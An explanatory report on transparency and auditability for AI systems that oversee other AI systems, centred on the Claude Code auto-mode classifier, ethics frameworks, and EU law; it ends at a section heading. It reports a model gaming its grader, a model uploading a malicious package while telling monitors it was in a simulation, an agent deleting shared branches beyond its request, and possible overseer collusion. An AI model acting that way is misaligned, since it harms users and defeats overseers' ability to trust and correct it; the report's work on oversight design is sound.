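# Transparency requirements for AI systems that govern other AI systems

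## What it means for one AI system to govern another

One AI system governs another when its decisions determine what the other system may do, how training changes it, or what people learn about its behaviour. Companies that build large language models now use AI for this work every day. A model may score another model's answers during training, or approve or refuse the commands that a coding agent proposes to run. An *overseer* is an AI system that approves, blocks, grades, corrects or reports on the behaviour of another AI system, called the *governed system*. The same model can fill either role. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, one copy of Claude often oversees another.

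People who depend on an overseer usually see only its output, such as a score, a refusal or a report with no findings. To judge whether they can rely on that output, they need to know how the overseer produced it, which takes documentation, stored records and access to the system. Somebody has to arrange these before the decision is made, because inputs that weren't stored can't be recovered afterward.

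### Four kinds of overseer

A *grader* scores a model's outputs during training. In reinforcement learning, the training algorithm uses these scores to adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The grader's mistakes therefore shape the governed system's behaviour. Anthropic used Claude models extensively as graders, monitors and scorers when it trained and evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, one of its 2026 models. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of that training run in February because the model had started to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model also kept collecting a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive caveats. The badly aimed reward had taught the governed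 system to satisfy the scorer, whether that scorer was a model or a fixed rule.

A *gatekeeper* approves or blocks an action before it happens. If it approves a harmful action, the harm may be done before anyone reviews it. This report's main example is the classifier in auto mode, a setting of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code in which a model reviews the agent's commands in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares auto mode with Auto-review, a similar mode in OpenAI's coding agent Codex.

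A *monitor* reads records afterwards and reports what it finds. In 2026 Anthropic searched its archives for cases in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. An initial scan searched roughly 481 million transcripts (the stored text of what a model received, wrote and did) for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as severe. Anthropic also runs monitors continuously over its staff's use of its models. That pipeline narrows the flagged cases to about 50 a week, which Anthropic's researchers read themselves.

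An *automated auditor* tests a model, typically before release, by placing it in invented situations. Anthropic released one such tool, Petri, as open source in October 2025. In Petri, one model acts as the auditor, holding long conversations with the model under test and simulating the users and tools in them. A second model, the judge, scores the transcripts for behaviour such as deception. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute made it a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that outsiders would have reason to treat the results as neutral.

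### Why people hand this work to AI

The most obvious reason to have one AI system oversee another is that there is too much for people to review. Reading 9.2 million transcripts at one minute each would take a person working full time more than seventy years. Testing has the same problem, because a new model can behave in far more ways than a research team can try by hand. With Petri, researchers can test a hypothesis about a model's behaviour with a few minutes of their own effort.

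Speed makes the problem worse when the governed system is an agent, a model that pursues a goal through a series of actions. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says that agents that work faster than any person and interact with other agents are hard to supervise in real time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that human approval of each action becomes impossible as chains of actions grow longer, and it lists AI-assisted oversight alongside approval checkpoints and batch review. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) observes that a person who steps in on every action removes the autonomy for which they deployed the agent, while one who watches only aggregate patterns may recognise a harm too late to prevent it.

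Human attention also limits oversight. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a trade-off in which someone who approves a plan cannot catch a wrong detail in a later command, while someone who sees every command may overlook the one that matters among hundreds. By Anthropic's count in August 2026, Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, but that figure alone is weak evidence of inattention because most commands are harmless. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and fell to about 5 percent after fifty or more prompts.

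The testers worked in an artificial environment on projects that were not their own, so they had less to lose than a developer at work. Anthropic also has an interest in the comparison because it sells the replacement. The decline over a session is harder to attribute to either factor. Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3 percent of single permission requests, which suggests that people do exercise judgement when they face fewer and larger decisions.

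### Why the overseer needs scrutiny in turn

When people hand oversight to a model, they have a new system to check. Anthropic's 2026 disclosures contain several cases where that check mattered. In one, before its search of 481 million transcripts, the company used an AI agent to search about 141,000 for relevant material, and in July it reported three break-ins. That count depended on the agent's search, which nobody had checked and which had missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic's staff came across them in August while collecting material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, and found a fourth incident there.

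An overseer can also accept the governed system's claims without checking them. In the most serious of the four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository for Python software, while repeatedly stating in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic later ran new monitors on the transcript, the ones that read the model's reasoning accepted this account and would have missed the incident.

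Oversight can also fail because of how people use or configure the overseer. While training its models, Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms, so flawed training tasks stayed in use. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant only for internal use stopped the filters from blocking or logging what they flagged. The setting covered about 50,000 contractors. Without some other record, outsiders can't tell whether an overseer has stopped working or has nothing to report.

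When the overseer and the governed system are versions of the same model, another risk is that they collude, with the grader or monitor systematically hiding the other's misconduct. Anthropic considered this for Mythos Preview and judged it unlikely. Its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, a substantial minority of which they chose by random sampling, text searches and other methods that did not depend on any model's score. This independence matters because a sample selected by a dishonest overseer could not have exposed its dishonesty. The researchers found few important misses and no sign of deliberate tampering, though they could read only a small sample of what a training run produces in that time.

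### A deployed gatekeeper: auto mode in Claude Code

Claude Code is an AI agent that reads files, edits them and runs commands on a user's machine to carry out a programming task the user describes. In manual mode, it asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes a classifier that replaces most of those prompts by judging risky actions before they run. The classifier is a general language model with a long set of written instructions.

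The classifier is for cases like this one, which Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a body of code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Anthropic calls such conduct overeager, meaning that the agent is trying to help but goes further than the user authorised.

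Most of the agent's actions do not reach the classifier. Tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and text searches, run immediately, as do commands that the user's own narrow rules permit. The agent may also edit files inside the project folder without review, because version control lets a person examine those edits later. Claude Code suspends any user rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, since such a rule would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier. User rules that forbid an action or require a prompt take effect before the classifier runs. The classifier reviews the remaining actions: shell commands, web requests, calls to external services, file operations outside the project, and the start of any subagent (a further agent that takes over part of the task). The branch deletion is a shell command, so the classifier reviews it.

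The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls (the commands themselves). Claude Code removes all other text the agent wrote, so that the agent's arguments cannot influence the classifier's decision. It also removes tool outputs, such as web pages and file contents, because an attacker could plant instructions in them. For the branch deletion, the classifier receives the user's request and the commands, but not any justification the agent may have offered.

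Because the classifier does not see the agent's messages or the tool output, it cannot distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it made up. When Anthropic added both, the classifier became worse at catching overeager actions. With tool calls alone, it missed the fewest but blocked things that users had plainly requested. Withholding the agent's prose protects against the kind of persuasion that defeated the reasoning-based monitors in the Mythos 5 case, but by Anthropic's own test, auto mode would have blocked only two of the three main incidents.

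The classifier works in up to two stages. In the first, it produces a single token, the smallest unit of text that a model generates, meaning either block or allow. It is instructed to lean towards blocking. If the answer is allow, the action runs. If the answer is block, the classifier gets the same material again, but the final instruction is now to reason before deciding. The second stage clears many harmless actions that the first one stopped, but it also lets a few more dangerous ones through. In the March tests, the two stages together missed 17 percent of a small set of real overeager actions.

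The classifier's first stage answers with a single token, so it gives no reason when it clears an action. Because most reviewed actions clear at this stage, most of the classifier's approvals come without a *rationale*, the reasons that an overseer states for a decision.

**Rules and exceptions.** The instructions consist of a fixed part, the same for every user, and three parts that users can change: a description of the trusted environment, a list of things to block and a list of exceptions. The fixed part directs the classifier to judge what a command would actually do, including the contents of any script it runs. The default list has more than twenty block rules, which Anthropic sorts into four groups:

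- destroying data or sending it outside
- weakening security, for instance by switching off logs
- acting on things the agent has no basis to trust, such as code from unknown sources
- bypassing review or affecting other people's work

The exceptions are narrow. For example, the agent may install software packages that the project already lists. The classifier considers the user's intent after the rules and exceptions, and has to interpret it strictly. A request to clean up branches does not authorise a mass deletion, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than an instruction. Anthropic has since divided the block rules into hard and soft rules. Hard rules, which by default cover sending data outside, apply whatever the user says. An exception or a user message that specifically describes the action can override a soft rule.

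When the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the boundary. After a mistaken block, the agent usually needs only one retry. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and a person decides. Claude Code also blocks the action if the classifier's response is unusable, but leaves it out of the list of denials that the user can open.

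The classifier checks a task when the agent delegates it to a subagent, because the agent's instruction looks to the subagent like a request from the user. It reviews the subagent's work again at the end. If it finds a problem then, the results still go through, but with a warning added.

Auto mode was optional at first and became the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026. Its design has since changed, as Anthropic's November documentation shows.

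| | March 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model behind the classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 5 by default; users can select another |
| Input | User messages and tool calls | Also the project's file of standing instructions and, before some destructive commands, a note on unsaved work; read-only lookups left out |
| Reason returned after a block | A reason for the denial | In most sessions, only the name of the matched rule |
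| Unattended run that reaches the limit of blocks | Claude Code ends the run | The action does not run, and the agent carries on |

A question about why auto mode allowed something in April may thus have a different answer from the same question about November.

### Transparency, inspection, explanation, audit, auditability and accountability

Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) note in *Can AI be Auditable?* that people often confuse transparency, explainability and auditability. The example of auto mode helps to distinguish them.

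*Transparency* is the availability of information about a system's design, data, rules and decisions to those who need it. Auto mode's rules are fairly transparent. Anthropic has published the design, and users can print the full default rules with one command and the rules in force on their machine with another. Neither printout covers how training shaped the model that applies the rules.

*Inspection* is the direct examination of a system's rules, data, records or internal workings. A developer who reads the blocked commands in the list of recent denials is inspecting the gatekeeper. That list contains only denials, so it doesn't show harmful actions that got through. Anthropic's staff have white-box access, which means they can also examine a model's weights and internal activity. An outsider with black-box access can only submit inputs and study the outputs.

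An *explanation* gives the grounds for a particular decision. After a block, the developer may see the label "Data Exfiltration", which identifies the rule but not what in the command matched it. The second stage's reasoning gives more detail, but it could be a plausible story that has little to do with what produced the verdict. A *faithful explanation* names the actual cause. An approval at the first stage has no explanation to test for faithfulness.

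An *audit* is a structured check of a system or organisation against stated criteria, ending in a finding. An auditor of auto mode might draw a thousand decisions at random, compare each with the written rules and report how often the classifier applied them correctly. The developer who browses the denials is only inspecting, because they have no criteria and reach no finding. Verma and colleagues also require an audit to be independent, and they observe that outsiders give less credit to an organisation's audits of itself.

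A system is *auditable* if it produces and keeps enough trustworthy evidence for an audit to reach a finding. The auditor with a thousand decisions needs to know, for each one, what the classifier received, which model and rules were in force, and what the verdict was. Verma and colleagues hold that a system can be auditable without being transparent or explainable, though both help. Nobody can say why the classifier gave a one-token approval, but an auditor who has the stored input and the rules of that day can judge whether it was right. That evidence was missing for the contractors' conversations because the filters had logged nothing, so anyone who wanted to find the dangerous exchanges had to return to the raw transcripts.

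*Accountability* concerns who must answer for a decision and put things right. Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls's principle of explicability covers both accountability and how a system works. The classifier cannot be accountable in this sense, and the people who can be are spread across several organisations. Anthropic writes the fixed instructions and the default rules. A company's administrators can add rules that individual developers cannot remove. Developers add their own exceptions, and what they type during a session can lift a block. If the branch deletion had gone through, an investigator would need to find out whether a default rule, an administrator's entry, a developer's exception or the wording of the request had cleared it, and a single token meaning "allow" would not show which.

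## Turning ethical principles into requirements that can be checked

An investigator is more likely to find a record of who or what approved a deletion if a written requirement obliged someone to keep one. But much of the published guidance on AI consists of broad ethical principles such as "AI should be transparent". Nobody can test a gatekeeper against that principle until someone decides what information the principle covers, who should receive it and what counts as a failure.

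### Five principles drawn from forty-seven

So many organisations published principles for AI in the late 2010s that Floridi and Cowls (2019), in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, warned of a "market for principles", in which people could shop for the list they liked best. To see whether the lists agreed, they compared six of them. Each was at most three years old, concerned AI's effects on society as a whole, and came from a reputable body of at least national scope:

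- the Asilomar AI Principles, from a 2017 conference under the Future of Life Institute
- the Montreal Declaration for Responsible AI
- the general principles in *Ethically Aligned Design*, by the engineers' association IEEE
- a statement by the European Commission's advisory group on ethics
- five principles in a report by a committee of the UK House of Lords
- the tenets of the Partnership on AI, whose members include companies, researchers and civil society groups

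Floridi and Cowls counted 47 principles, excluding items about research practice and the organisations' own aims. Many of these fitted under four headings that bioethicists already used. *Beneficence* means doing good, and *non-maleficence* means avoiding harm, including breaches of privacy and misuse. *Autonomy*, in their version, means that people keep the power to choose which decisions to hand to machines and can take any of them back. *Justice* covers sharing benefits fairly and avoiding discrimination.

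These headings did not cover demands found in all six documents that people be able to understand how AI systems reach decisions and hold someone to account for them. The documents used terms such as transparency, intelligibility and accountability for these demands, which Floridi and Cowls joined in a fifth principle, explicability. It covers both how a system works and who is responsible for the way it works. The explanation of how it works has to be intelligible to customers and patients as well as to engineers. Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) had already used the same five principles in *AI4People* to support twenty policy recommendations for Europe.

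Floridi and Cowls single out explicability because the other four principles depend on it. For example, people can't tell whether a gatekeeper does good or harm unless they know what it blocks and what it lets through. A developer deciding whether to delegate approvals to it needs to know how it would act in their place. If it treats someone unjustly, that person needs to know whom to hold accountable, which requires some understanding of why the outcome occurred.

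The framework spread quickly. The European Commission's expert group on AI largely adopted it in its 2019 guidelines, which influenced a recommendation by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, that reached 42 countries. Floridi chaired the AI4People project and also sat on the Commission's expert group, which makes this spread weaker evidence of agreement. Floridi and Cowls acknowledge that all six documents they compared came from global initiatives or from Western liberal democracies.

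They also point out that the documents often use similar words for different things. Under justice, the Montreal Declaration calls for eliminating discrimination, the Asilomar Principles for shared prosperity, and the European ethics group for protecting solidarity in areas such as social insurance. A team that adopts "justice" as a requirement for its gatekeeper therefore still has to decide most of what to measure.

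### Is explicability a principle or only a means?

Some ethicists accept that AI systems should be explicable but deny that this calls for a new principle. *Explicability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Ursin, Timmermann and Steger, 2022) concludes that in medicine the four older principles already cover explicability, so a fifth would add nothing. It argues that doctors must explain AI-assisted findings because human oversight prevents harm, because patients cannot give informed consent to what they do not understand, and because justice requires that patients be able to appeal.

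Critics also object to calling explicability a moral principle. They see a moral principle as a general norm of conduct that concerns final ends, such as being just or doing no harm. People want explanations in order to pursue those ends, so on this view explicability is a condition about knowledge that moral principles impose only in some circumstances. In theory, a model that nobody could explain might violate no ethical requirement.

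Defenders reply that this test for a principle is too strict. In the early version of the bioethical framework, the four principles sat between moral theories and practical rules, and they counted as principles because people who held different theories could all accept them. Explicability can qualify in the same way, since any plausible moral theory will condemn a professional who relies on a tool they know they cannot understand when others may be harmed. Another precedent is the "mutuality principle" proposed in bioethics, which requires people to seek ways for the basic values to strengthen one another. Like explicability, it is about the other four principles and cannot be derived from them.

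Another objection is that explicability imposes a double standard, since human judgement is often opaque too. Doctors, for example, cannot always say what led them to a diagnosis. Defenders answer that an outsider can often explain a doctor's decision from the training and professional norms the doctor has absorbed, whereas a model has no comparable social background. Auto mode's written rules supply only part of that background.

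The defenders make a good case that a principle can serve other principles, but they do not refute the critics' main observation that explanations matter because of what people can do with them. Anyone who writes requirements can apply this observation by asking which harm, choice or injustice each demand for information would help someone deal with, and dropping the demand if there is no answer.

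Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, objects on different grounds. He argues that society expects people to explain particular decisions, such as the refusal of a loan, because of their context and potential harm, but does not expect them to explain every decision they make. In his view, a principle that applies to AI systems as such has the wrong target and would burden many low-risk uses for no benefit.

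Robbins argues that an explanation lets a person accept, disregard, challenge or overrule a decision only if that person already knows which considerations are acceptable. The "catch" in his title is that anyone who has a list of acceptable considerations can write it into ordinary software and doesn't need machine learning. He concludes that decisions that require an explanation should not be made by machine learning.

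As gatekeepers show, people can know what counts as a good reason without being able to program a computer to recognise it. Anthropic has written down the rules for what auto mode blocks, but ordinary software could not apply them, because whether "clean up old branches" authorises a deletion on a shared server depends on what the user meant.

Robbins's point about particular decisions holds up better. A gatekeeper that reviews thousands of commands need not explain each one. He also notes that explaining decisions only on request can fail, because someone wrongly refused a loan by an algorithm may not know that anything has gone wrong. Likewise, nobody may notice when a gatekeeper silently approves a harmful command. It therefore makes sense to record every decision and require an explanation only for those that can do serious damage. The European expert group's guidelines allow this, since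 they make the degree of explicability depend on the context and on how serious an error would be. Where nobody can explain a model's output, they suggest other measures, such as traceability and auditability.

### Tools for putting principles into practice

In *From What to How* (2019), Jessica Morley, Floridi, Libby Kinsey and Anat Elhalal searched academic databases and the web for methods that developers could use to act on the five principles. They sorted the results into a grid of the five principles against seven stages of development, which run from the business case through design, data and testing to monitoring after release. In *The Third Moment of AI Ethics* (2025), Hladikova, Wang and Martinho count 106 tools and methods in the grid.

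The tools were unevenly spread. The largest group served explicability at the testing stage and consisted of techniques that explain a model's output after it is produced. These techniques do little to help a team that is still designing a gatekeeper decide what it should record. Most of the tools were also hard to use, and the reviewers found little evidence that any of them made AI systems easier to govern.

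*Ethics as a Service* (Morley, Elhalal and colleagues, 2021) argues that guidance on applying ethical principles to AI fails because nearly all of it is either too flexible or too strict. Flexible guidance lets a company choose whichever reading of a principle suits it and claim to be ethical without changing anything, which is known as ethics washing. Strict guidance imposes one formula everywhere from the top, although people disagree about what a principle requires and the answer differs between, say, a hospital and a school. It also treats a system as finished at release, even though the system's effects depend on who later uses it and for what.

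A transparency requirement for a gatekeeper can easily be too loose or too strict. A blog post about the gatekeeper's design would satisfy "The gatekeeper shall be transparent." If the requirement were instead "The gatekeeper shall give written reasons for every decision," auto mode would have to give up its quick first stage, and users would wait for reasons on commands that nobody will ever question.

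Morley and colleagues name other weaknesses. Many tools diagnose a problem, such as bias in a dataset, but offer little help in correcting it. Developers often set the criteria a tool uses to assess their own work. They also tend to run a tool once, for compliance, then forget about it. To prevent this, Morley and colleagues propose assessing a system at three or more points. *Validation* checks whether the team is building the right system, *verification* whether it is building the system in the right way, and *evaluation* whether the released system still works as it should. Auto mode changed so much during 2026 that an assessment of the March version would have revealed little about the version in use in November.

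#### What practitioners say gets in the way

For *Operationalising AI ethics*, Morley, Kinsey and colleagues (2021) surveyed 54 people who work with AI and interviewed six more to find out what holds developers back. Of those surveyed, 91 percent called it very important to design AI products ethically, but their understanding of ethics was narrow. Respondents most often said their companies followed the principles of privacy and security (41 percent), while 7 percent named autonomy. The researchers suggest that data protection leads because the law already compels companies to pay for it.

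Respondents disagreed about who was responsible for a product's ethical design. Twenty-four percent thought everyone involved in the product should be responsible, and only 13 percent assigned any responsibility to the executive team. Fewer than two thirds were confident they knew whom to approach with a concern. Interviewees warned that a developer who feels responsible but lacks support from senior managers risks retaliation and burnout.

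The survey also compared the resources people had used with those they wanted. The gap was widest for practical aids. Only 13 percent had used ethical design specifications, while 28 percent said they would find them useful. For codes of conduct, the figures were 20 and 24 percent. Only 6 percent had used an outside ethics audit. Several interviewees asked for enforceable standards, provided they were concrete enough to act on. One said that developers want to do the right thing but "we just don't know what that is or how to do it."

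These figures come from a small group. The researchers recruited survey participants through social media and mailing lists, which probably attracted people interested in ethics, and all six interviewees were in the UK. Still, the demand for specifications over codes is what one would expect if the main obstacle were turning principles into design decisions.

#### Dividing the responsibility

*Ethics as a Service*, named after cloud computing services, proposes splitting a company's ethics work between two groups. Morley and colleagues compare this arrangement to renting a platform on which a company builds its own software. They prefer it to leaving ethics entirely to a third party, which is like renting finished software and results in standards that do not fit the company's product. They also prefer it to having the company do everything itself, which is like renting bare infrastructure,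 because nobody outside would check the company's choices.

An independent, multidisciplinary board would write the ethical code after consulting the people the company's systems affect. It would also set the process developers must follow, offer a range of proven tools, and regularly audit the company's overall conduct. The company's developers would define what each principle means for their product, choose and apply the tools, and publish which decisions they made, when and why. For a gatekeeper, the board might require every rule to have a named author, while the developers would decide which actions count as destructive and defend that definition in public.

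The split makes it harder for a company to assess its own work and keeps the people who know the product involved. Morley and colleagues leave several practical questions open. Paying the board's members might compromise them. A board that also carries out the audits would be judging a process it had designed. Nobody has yet settled who may stop a project that turns out to be harmful. Digital Catapult, a British organisation that works with AI start-ups, was trying out part of the scheme in 2021.

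#### Have the tools changed anything?

Later research gives little sign that they have. Hladikova and colleagues review several studies in which developers approved of ethical guidelines but did not take them into account in their work, including a survey that found the guidelines had almost no effect on professional behaviour. They then built a website based on Morley's grid, leaving out entries that were no longer available. The tool is organised by stage of development and has a section for makers of self-driving cars. In January 2024 they sent a survey about it to 40 companies in that industry and received nine responses, seven of them complete. The respondents found the tool relatable but still too general, and asked for precise instructions and examples.

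Nine volunteers cannot represent an industry, and companies ignore surveys for many reasons. Neither this survey nor the earlier one by Morley's group compared systems built with such tools to systems built without them. The research supports the conclusion that few developers use the tools, but it is still unknown whether the tools work for those who do.

### Starting from the people who need the information

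IEEE 7001-2021, a technical standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, takes a more direct approach to testable requirements. It defines levels of transparency, from 0 (none) up to 5, separately for each group that needs information: users, the general public and bystanders, certifiers, incident investigators, and the lawyers and expert witnesses who deal with disputes. The same system can have a high level for one group and a low level for another.

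The levels for users show how the scale works. At the lowest level above zero, users have documentation that explains how the system generally works. At level 3, they can ask the system to explain its most recent action and get a brief, immediate answer. At level 4, they can also ask what it would do in a situation they describe. An assessor can check each of these by trying it, and a buyer can write "level 3 for users" into a contract.

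Auto mode's published rules and documentation resemble the lowest of these levels. Its one-token approvals fall short of level 3 because a user who asks for the reason gets no answer. Applying the standard would reveal that gap, but the standard does not specify which level a given system needs, so someone still has to judge what is at stake. An assessor who checks only that the system gives an answer will also not learn whether that answer faithfully explains the decision.

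People who build systems of several cooperating AI agents describe similar divisions. In *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 employees of a large technology company who had built such systems and used them in their own work. Eight had technical jobs, such as software development, and five had roles such as product manager or designer. The interviewers asked only one direct question about transparency, but participants kept raising it when discussing other topics.

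They meant different things by transparency. Some wanted users to know a system's limits, and one remarked that companies list everything a product can do but very rarely what it cannot do. Another thought it too early to offer users much transparency and wanted developers to see the inner workings so they could find faults. A third wanted detailed views for developers and summaries for users. A fourth asked for audit logs that would let both groups follow the agents' messages step by step. Naik and colleagues group these needs by whether they belong to developers, users or people responsible for governance.

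All the participants worked for one company, and the researchers excluded its senior executives. Because everyone interviewed had built a system, their views on what other users or auditors need are partly second-hand. They are better placed to describe the technical difficulty, which is that an error can pass from one agent to the next, so the agent that causes the damage may not be the one that made the mistake. An investigator could not see this from a record of a single agent's decisions. If a gatekeeper approves a task for a subagent and the subagent later deletes something, the investigator needs to be able to connect the deletion to the approval.

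### From principle to test: a worked example

Suppose auto mode had allowed the branch deletion and a team had lost several days of work. The relevant principle is explicability, which covers how the system works and who is responsible. In this case, that means explaining why the gatekeeper allowed the command and identifying whose rule or instruction cleared it.

The developer wants to know whether to reword requests or remove an exception, and the company's administrator wants to know whether other teams face the same risk. An investigator needs the most detail, because they have to establish what happened without relying on anyone's memory. If the requirement meets the investigator's needs, the company can use the same material to give the others shorter answers.

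The requirement should avoid both faults that Morley and colleagues describe, and it should reserve the greatest effort for the decisions that can do the most harm. One version would be:

> The operator keeps a record of each gatekeeper review for 90 days. The record includes what the classifier received, which model version evaluated the action, the verdict at each stage, the rules in force and who wrote each rule. Records of a subagent's actions identify the task that started the subagent. If an approved action deleted data or sent it outside the project, the operator can identify the rule, exception or user message that allowed it within two working days.

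The evidence consists of the records, an archive of past rule sets, and a working copy of every model version used during the 90 days. The model copies matter because an investigator may have to rerun a decision.

The test has two parts, one for each half of the requirement. To check that the records are complete, a tester draws 300 reviewed actions at random and looks for the record of each. The tester must draw them from a separate source, such as the command logs kept on users' machines, because a sample of the gatekeeper's own records would miss any action it failed to record. The operator passes if all 300 records exist and are complete.

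If a share *p* of all records is missing, the probability that a random sample of *n* actions contains no gap is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With one record in a hundred missing and a sample of 300, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so the operator would fail about 19 times out of 20. With a sample of 50, the same operator would fail only about 40 percent of the time.

To check that the operator can trace responsibility, staff stage twenty deletions in a test project. The classifier approves each one because of a single known cause: a default exception, an administrator's entry, a developer's exception or the wording of the request. An investigator who hasn't been told the causes must identify them from the evidence. For example, the investigator can rerun the classifier on the stored input with one entry removed. If the classifier now blocks the command on repeated runs, the approval depended on that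 entry. The operator passes if the investigator names the right cause in at least 18 of the 20 cases. Guessing among the four causes would get about five right.

The requirement also needs a consequence for operators who fail it. A reasonable one is that a human must again approve destructive commands until the operator passes, and that a named manager is responsible for switching back to human approval. To pass while using auto mode, an operator would need fuller records than the list of denials that users can open.

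The table applies the same steps to all five principles. It is an illustration created for this report, and its thresholds do not come from any standard. An organisation would have to choose and defend its own thresholds.

| Principle | Question | Who asks | Requirement | Evidence | Passes if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficence | Does the gatekeeper let useful work proceed? | Developers who use the agent | It rarely blocks acceptable actions | 1,000 real actions that human reviewers judged acceptable | It blocks no more than 10 |
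| Non-maleficence | Does it stop actions that destroy or leak data? | The security team | It catches nearly all harmful actions | 200 harmful test actions that its builders have not seen | It lets through no more than 10 |
| Autonomy | Can people take the decision back? | Developers and administrators | An authorised person can halt the agent and return to manual approval at any time | 20 unannounced drills during real tasks | No new action runs after the halt in any drill |
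| Justice | Do its mistakes fall more heavily on some users? | Users who write in other languages | It treats the same request alike in every supported language | 1,000 acceptable tasks, with the request translated into each language | Block rates differ by no more than 3 percentage points |
| Explicability | Why did it allow this action, and who is responsible? | Incident investigators | Every decision has a record, and the operator can trace the cause of destructive approvals | Decision records, archived rules and model versions | All 300 sampled records are complete, and the investigator traces 18 of 20 staged deletions |

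Auto mode had a 17 percent miss rate in the March 2026 tests, so it would probably have failed the non-maleficence test, which allows 5 percent. Its builders could lower the rate by making it block more actions, but it would then block more acceptable ones too and might fail the beneficence test. The operator therefore has to run all five tests on the same version with the same settings. Otherwise, it could pass each test with a configuration that fails another.

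Choosing the thresholds is an ethical decision as well as a technical one, because it determines how much work a company will accept losing for a given amount of protection. Under Morley and colleagues' division of labour, the developers would propose the thresholds and publish their reasons, and the independent board would check whether the company kept to the thresholds. Where a statute already fixes a retention period or grants a right to an explanation, the company has to start from that requirement.

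## Finding out which laws already apply

The sample requirement for auto mode has the operator keep its records for 90 days. If the gatekeeper were a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act, 90 days would be too short, because the Act sets a minimum of six months. So a company has to find out which laws cover its overseer before it settles its own requirements.

Two European laws matter most. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use. It places most of its duties on *providers*, who develop a system or have it developed, and on *deployers*, who use it in their work. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over data about them, whatever technology processes it. Both laws can apply to companies based outside the EU. Neither has a category for overseers or agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* takes the preliminary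 view that the Act's general definitions already cover agents.

### Three questions about an overseer

1. Is the overseer a high-risk AI system, or part of one?
2. Does it process data about an identifiable person?
3. Does its decision significantly affect that person, and did a human really take part in it?

**High-risk status.** The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out two ways a system can become high-risk. It may be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs a third-party assessment under the laws in the Act's Annex I, such as those on medical devices and lifts. Or it may serve a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education, credit or law enforcement. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that the classification depends on the field of use, not the system's architecture. The same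 gatekeeper can therefore be high-risk when it supervises one agent and not when it supervises another.

Many overseers fit the Act's definition of a safety component. The definition, as amended in 2026, includes any part of an AI system whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. The label has consequences only in certain settings, chiefly Annex I products and the critical infrastructure listed in Annex III. A gatekeeper that stops an agent from overloading an electricity grid is probably high-risk, while one that protects a website's code is not.

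The Commission's draft guidelines largely prevent a company from keeping an overseer out of the high-risk category by treating it as a separate product. According to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*, several systems, including agents that act together, count as one if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. Open Legal Blog Archive's *High risk AI system guidance published* (2026) adds that the draft still allows genuinely separable components to be treated separately. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains that adding a human reviewer does not change the classification. The Commission took comments on the draft until 23 July 2026, so a company should check these points against the final version.

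Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems, such as those that only perform a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a human assessment, provided they do not materially influence the outcome. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, meaning that they automatically evaluate a person's characteristics or behaviour. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database.

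Many overseers are general-purpose models with written instructions, which makes it harder to tell who the provider is. *Regulating AI Agents* reports that the draft guidelines treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses in all its materials. A company that uses such a system for a high-risk purpose can itself become the provider, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026). Since the 2026 amendment, the original provider must give that company documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and technical access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A company that ignores such a ban takes on the provider's duties but has no right to the information it needs to fulfil them.

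An overseer that reads prompts, emails or files will nearly always process some personal data. The GDPR's general duties then apply, such as having a lawful basis for the processing and telling people how their data is used.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people stronger rights when a decision is based "solely" on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports that many scholars have doubts about these rights, partly because the word "solely" excludes so many decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed that gap in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment by reading the word "decision" broadly. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. By the same logic, a monitor's flag can itself be the decision if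 an employee simply confirms every flag.

### The questions applied to three overseers

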